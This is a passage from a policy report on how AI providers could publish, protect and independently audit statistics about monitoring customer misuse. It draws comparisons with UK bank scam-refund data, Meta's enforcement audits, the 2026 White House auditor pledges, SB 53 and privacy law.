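Current expectations are much lower. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on how much they disclose, and one of its indicators is whether they publish statistics on enforcing their usage policies. A count of bans alone would seem to satisfy that indicator.

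### Would the figures help attackers?

A criminal can learn more by comparing columns than from a single figure. He can see that the API is a better place for scams than the chat product, and that it is worth opening a second API account after a ban. Reading that the provider catches 60% of API accounts used for cyberattacks doesn't teach him how to avoid being caught.

A spam network can discover both facts by trial and error, since losing a few accounts does it little harm. Secrecy is more useful against someone who wants help with a pathogen and can't risk attracting attention even once. A provider therefore has a good reason to publish less about biological weapons than about scams.

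Delaying publication helps if the provider uses the time to fix what it found. If the API team cuts the life of returning accounts from 25 days in June to two by November, the June figure is of little use to anyone planning an attack. Without that fix, publishing the figure in November helps attackers as much as publishing it in June would have. A provider could reasonably withhold a figure until it has fixed the problem, but it needs a final deadline, such as one year, because the worst weaknesses would otherwise stay secret the longest.

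A provider could also publish a range instead of an exact number. Meta has long done this for rare violations. Its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) gives the share of Facebook views that went to terrorist propaganda as "at most 0.05%". Replacing the recall for API cyberattacks with "40% to 80%" would lose almost no information, because the estimate's interval is already 40% to 75%. For chat scams, where the estimate is much more precise, the same range could hide a fall from 75% to 45%.

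The provider can also give different readers different amounts of detail.

| | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | The sample report, with ranges for biological weapons | Exact figures for each model and type of harm | The records behind them |
| Weaknesses | Those the provider has fixed | Unfixed ones, with a date for the repair | How the provider found them |
| Test accounts | Number and type of harm | A description of each scenario | Full scripts and the list of accounts |
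| Detection methods | A general description | Alert thresholds | Thresholds, software and methods of linking accounts |

The AI Security Institute accepts that developers needn't share commercially sensitive details of their safeguards with everyone involved in an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors and companies publish summarised or redacted reports, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full version.

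A company could abuse this arrangement by claiming that an embarrassing figure is too dangerous to publish. To make that harder, it should set a rule for which figures to withhold or make less precise before it knows the results. The auditor should then state publicly how many figures the company withheld and whether it followed the rule.

### How companies could game the figures

If a manager or regulator sets a target for one figure, staff may look for the easiest way to meet it. For example, they could increase referrals by sending the police violent short stories. A provider should therefore publish each figure with another that would get worse if staff met the target this way. It should publish recall and speed with precision, and the number of referrals with the share that the authorities acted on.

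Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%, but it doesn't give the share of removals that were wrong, which Meta planned to include in its next report. Meta had also changed its approach that year to allow more speech. A company that removes three-quarters fewer posts will make about three-quarters fewer mistakes even if its decisions are no more accurate. The share of removals that were wrong is much harder to improve just by removing fewer posts.

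Publishing recall and precision together doesn't help if the provider changes its definition of misuse. If the imaginary provider stops counting scans of a stranger's network as cyberattacks, it removes many of its hardest cases, and both figures may rise.

British figures on bank-transfer scams show how much definitions matter. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks somebody into sending money to an account the fraudster controls. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that losses in the year from October 2024 were about 21% lower than in 2023. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that claims rose in 2025. Frontier counted scams by the date they happened, and UK Finance by the date the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on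 average to report them, so many claims from 2025 probably concern older scams. When Frontier grouped its own data by the date of the claim and left out investment scams, its figures broadly matched UK Finance's.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), banks have reimbursed 88% of the money lost since October 2024 in claims within the scope of its rules, which were about 301,500 of 438,300 claims. Frontier's figure for the first year, which uses a wider definition of scams, is 65%. An AI provider could produce a similar gap by calculating recall only for the types of misuse its classifiers cover.

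Definitions sometimes have to change because new kinds of misuse appear. The provider should then calculate one half-year's figures under both definitions. If recall for that period is 60% under the old definition and 68% under the new one, and the next report gives 70% under the new one, recall has improved by two percentage points, and the other eight points of the apparent increase come from the change in definition.

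The provider should also revise old figures when new evidence arrives. The sample report estimates 800 missed API accounts in the cyberattack column. If police later seize a gang's records that identify 1,500 accounts the monitor missed in that period, recall was at most 1,200 / 2,700, or 44%. The provider should print this next to the original 60%. A provider that often revises its figures downwards is probably using a poor estimation method.

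### Comparing companies

Customers differ so much between providers that a ranking can easily be unfair. For example, the British Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) ranks the 14 largest banking groups by name on several measures, for the period up to October 7, 2024. The next table combines two of these measures for four of the groups. Its last column is approximate because the regulator calculates the two measures slightly differently.

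| Bank | Share of scam losses refunded | Lost to scams per £1 million sent | Lost and not refunded per £1 million sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | 85% | £207 | £31 |
| TSB | 80% | £278 | £56 |
| Metro Bank | 70% | £377 | £113 |
| AIB | 31% | £14 | £10 |

AIB ranks 12th out of 14 on refunds, but its customers lost so little to scams that their unrefunded losses were the smallest of the four. AIB may be good at stopping scams, or scammers may rarely target its customers.

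Rates can also exaggerate the importance of a small company, so readers should see the counts too. Nearly 11% of the transactions that the payment firm Guavapay received were scams, about 44 times the rate of the next-worst firm, but there were fewer than 10,000 scam payments. The rate was still worth knowing, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has stopped Guavapay from taking on new customers.

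To be fair to the firms that received the most scam payments, the regulator let them send evidence to the banks that had reported them and ask for corrections. Banks often disagreed about whether a payment counted, for example when a victim first moved money to their own account elsewhere. The regulator also did not compare individual firms with earlier years, because the data stopped in October. AI providers would need a similar right to challenge figures, especially if an outside organisation produced them.

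Common tests would make comparisons between AI providers fairer. An independent body could write the scenarios, open the same kinds of accounts with every provider, and keep the scripts secret. The differences in customers would then no longer matter. Chance still would, however. If one provider catches 34 of 40 test accounts and another catches 29, the gap could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true catch rates of 85% and 75%, the body would need

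n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 250

accounts at each provider, for each type of harm. With fewer, it would be better to publish each provider's interval and leave out the ranking.

Common tests would also cover small companies that can't produce a full report. Britain required only the 14 largest banking groups to submit data, although smaller firms received 34% of the scam money while accounting for 19% of the payments. The regulator measured the smaller firms using the large banks' records of where the money went. AI providers rarely know which competitor a scammer used, so test accounts are a more practical way to find a small provider with very weak monitoring.

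### Did naming the banks work?

The British regulator first published results for named banks in October 2023. Credit Connect's *Report highlights APP scam threat* (2023) reports that TSB refunded 91% of losses in 2022 and AIB 10%. In 2023, AIB refunded 9%, Danske Bank 13% and Monzo 17%, according to The Paypers' *PSR addresses APP scams in new report*. In the 2024 figures, these three banks still refunded the smallest shares, but their rates had risen to 31%, 24% and 25%.

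Bad publicity may not be the reason these banks became more generous. Overall refunds fell from 67% of losses in 2023 to 60% in the part of 2024 that the data cover. The banks also knew from December 2023 that refunds would soon be compulsory, so the three at the bottom may have been preparing for the new rule.

Frontier's evaluation found limited evidence that publication by itself changed what banks did to prevent fraud or how much they refunded. Most of the people Frontier interviewed mentioned the published data only when prompted. Banks mainly used the data to compare themselves with competitors and to support requests for investment. Customers didn't seem to leave the worst performers. But a few smaller firms said a poor result could attract attention from regulators or the press.

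Requiring banks to refund victims seems to have had a much larger effect. From October 2024, they had to refund most victims, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. One firm told Frontier that the rule led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scams cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Part of this difference is probably statistical, because unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. Frontier also had no comparison group, because the rule applied to every firm at once.

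Some of the improvement may have come from scams moving elsewhere. Losses to international transfers, which the refund rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. An AI provider's report could miss a similar shift if misusers moved from its own API to a cloud reseller that its figures don't cover. The figure in the coverage row would fall as they moved, which would help readers notice the shift.

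AI providers should expect even less pressure from their customers than the banks felt. Bank customers want protection from scams, so they have a reason to care about the results, but most API customers are not victims of the misuse, and many would prefer less monitoring. Regulators, investors, insurers and the provider's own engineers are the readers most likely to act on the figures. If nobody is liable for missed misuse, publishing the figures will probably do more to help companies that already want to improve than to push those that don't.

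Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has reported refunds under the new rule only for the whole market. It announced in *Publication of 2024 APP scams data* (2025) that it would publish the first months' data in aggregate instead of by firm. The market total doesn't show how much refund rates differ between firms, which Frontier found ranged from 21% to 94% after the change, partly because firms recorded data differently. The regulator plans to consult on its scam rules in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

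### What outside reviewers confirmed at Meta

Meta has had its enforcement figures reviewed twice, with very different methods. In 2018, it set up a group of seven outside experts in fields such as statistics and criminology, chaired by two Yale professors. Princeton University (2019) announced the results. According to Facebook's account in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019), the experts considered its measures reasonable and thought its method of checking reviewers' accuracy was well designed, "if executed as described". They had judged the design but had not confirmed that Facebook followed it.

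They also made 15 recommendations, one of which was that Meta publish how accurate its enforcement was. Meta committed to reporting on accuracy in 2022 and published its first worldwide figures in December 2025, more than six years after the recommendation. An outside review can therefore identify a missing figure quickly, but it can't make the company publish it.

In the second review, the accounting firm EY audited the figures for late 2021. According to Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Meta gave EY the data and documents it asked for and access to dozens of employees. EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned staff. It concluded that the calculations were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

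EY expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had identified, labelled or acted on the right content. If Meta's reviewers had labelled half of all breastfeeding photos as pornography, EY could have reached the same conclusion, as long as Meta counted the labels correctly. An AI provider with a similar audit could claim that outsiders had verified its 11 million bans when they had checked only that the bans were counted correctly.

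That kind of audit is still worthwhile, because large companies do make counting errors. Meta (2022) says it calculates each figure at least twice, the second time with separate software. The audited figures show that Facebook restored 54.1 million pieces of spam in the last quarter of 2021, although users had appealed only 21,600 removals. Most of the restorations must therefore have had another cause, such as Meta noticing its own mistakes. An AI provider should report all the bans it reverses, since a count of successful appeals could leave out nearly all of them.

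### Who could check an AI provider's figures

The people best placed to check a figure, and the access they need, depend on what it measures.

| Figure | Who could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Auditor | Server and billing records for all the provider's models |
| Precision | Auditor with expert reviewers | A random sample of bans, including the conversations |
| Recall | Auditor with expert reviewers | Control of the sampling, and the verdicts on unflagged accounts |
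| Speed and life of returning accounts | Independent testers | Ordinary accounts and the provider's permission |
| Referrals | Police or a regulator | Their own records of what they received |

To let an auditor check its precision figure, the provider should first hand over a fixed list of its bans. The auditor then picks the sample, so the provider can't revise those cases in advance. The auditor doesn't need to repeat the whole review. If at least 5% of the provider's verdicts are wrong, a random check of 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 5%.

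Recall is harder to check because the provider's sample includes the conversations of thousands of innocent people. The auditor could avoid reading most of them by secretly adding known examples of misuse to the sample. If the provider's reviewers miss four out of ten of these, they are probably missing many real cases too, and the published recall is too high.

Testing the monitor's speed requires the least access, since anyone can open an account. But a tester who asks for malware may break the provider's rules, and perhaps the law. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for research and auditing done in good faith. Without that protection, outside researchers will test the monitor only if the provider approves them.

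Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and assess the whole company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. For misuse monitoring, a provider could reach something like the second level now, because drawing samples and running test accounts needs no new technology.

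An auditor whom the provider pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want to require auditors to disclose their financial ties, prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also suggest a public body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the US. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing, but these safeguards would restrict those organisations too.

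They also warn that an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days, because models and users change. For example, recall measured last month can be irrelevant once a new model is released. An auditor could therefore check the method once a year and let automated tests run every week.

### The December 2026 deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 4 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, they will form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce how they will introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

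Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who publishes nothing for years.

It is also unclear whether the auditors will look at misuse by customers. The White House says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes a model acting unexpectedly on its own rather than a customer using it to write ransomware. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, so the pledges may not cover their monitoring of the models they resell.

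The companies are now choosing their auditors, who will need something to audit. A provider could ask its auditor to confirm a few figures from the sample report, starting with coverage and precision, which need the least new work. The task force could then ask the other five providers for the same figures.

### What the new AI laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar structure but a 72-hour deadline. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, and to report serious incidents.

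None of these texts, as adopted, requires a provider to publish the precision, recall or speed of its misuse monitoring. They focus on rare disasters. SB 53, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An ordinary scam network using an API falls far below that threshold.

SB 53 could still make voluntary figures more trustworthy. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own frameworks. If a provider committed in its framework to measuring recall every six months and publishing the result, it could be fined for making up a figure.

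Incident reports also give different information from regular statistics. In October 2026, the White House task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company with bad monitoring may report few incidents because it hasn't noticed them. Regulators who received only incident reports could mistake that company for the safest one.

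### Costs and privacy

A large provider could afford to produce the sample report. Re-reviewing 385 bans in each of the four larger categories and all 340 bans over biological weapons would mean 1,880 cases per half-year, which at an hour each is about two full-time jobs. Reviewing unflagged accounts and running 200 test accounts might take a few more people. Britain's scam rules cost payment firms an estimated extra £44 million to £56 million a year, but that includes fraud prevention and handling claims, so it is a poor guide to the cost of publishing figures.

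Privacy is a more serious objection than cost. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, notes that people may tell an AI model things they would tell a therapist, and that linking those conversations to a verified identity could do considerable harm. Auditors who check precision should therefore see the conversations without names wherever possible.

US law may also limit what a government can demand. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), compares AI monitoring with two older systems. One is the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to keep records and file reports. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974, noting that the government needed legal process to see the records, that the rules covered specific types of transaction, and that they had a clear connection to law enforcement. But later decisions have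 given more protection to emails and location data, and conversations with an AI model can be at least as revealing.

The second comparison is with the law on child sexual abuse material. Companies that must report such material don't have to look for it. US appeals courts have accepted this arrangement partly because, as one court put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

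A provider that chooses to read a random sample of unflagged accounts to measure recall is a private company checking its own service. But if a law ordered it to read them and pass what it found to the police, a court might treat the provider as acting for the government, and the reading as a search without a warrant. A law that required providers to measure recall only with test accounts would avoid most of this problem, because no customer's conversations would be read.

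De Mello Barreto points out that a duty to report only what a company finds may lead some companies not to look. Similarly, a provider could avoid publishing a low recall figure by never sampling its unflagged accounts. A fixed table would at least make this visible, because the provider would have to write "not measured" in the recall row every six months.

De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards for a legal monitoring regime. The regime could cover only attempts at specific, catastrophic kinds of misuse, forbid companies from handing over unflagged conversations in bulk, and require them to delete data after a set period. Users could sue if somebody improperly accessed or shared their data. Most of these rules are compatible with the sample report, which contains no conversations. The deletion rule would make auditing somewhat harder, because an auditor can't re-review a ban once the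 evidence has been deleted. The provider could draw the audit sample before the deadline, keep only those few thousand cases, and delete them when the auditor has finished.
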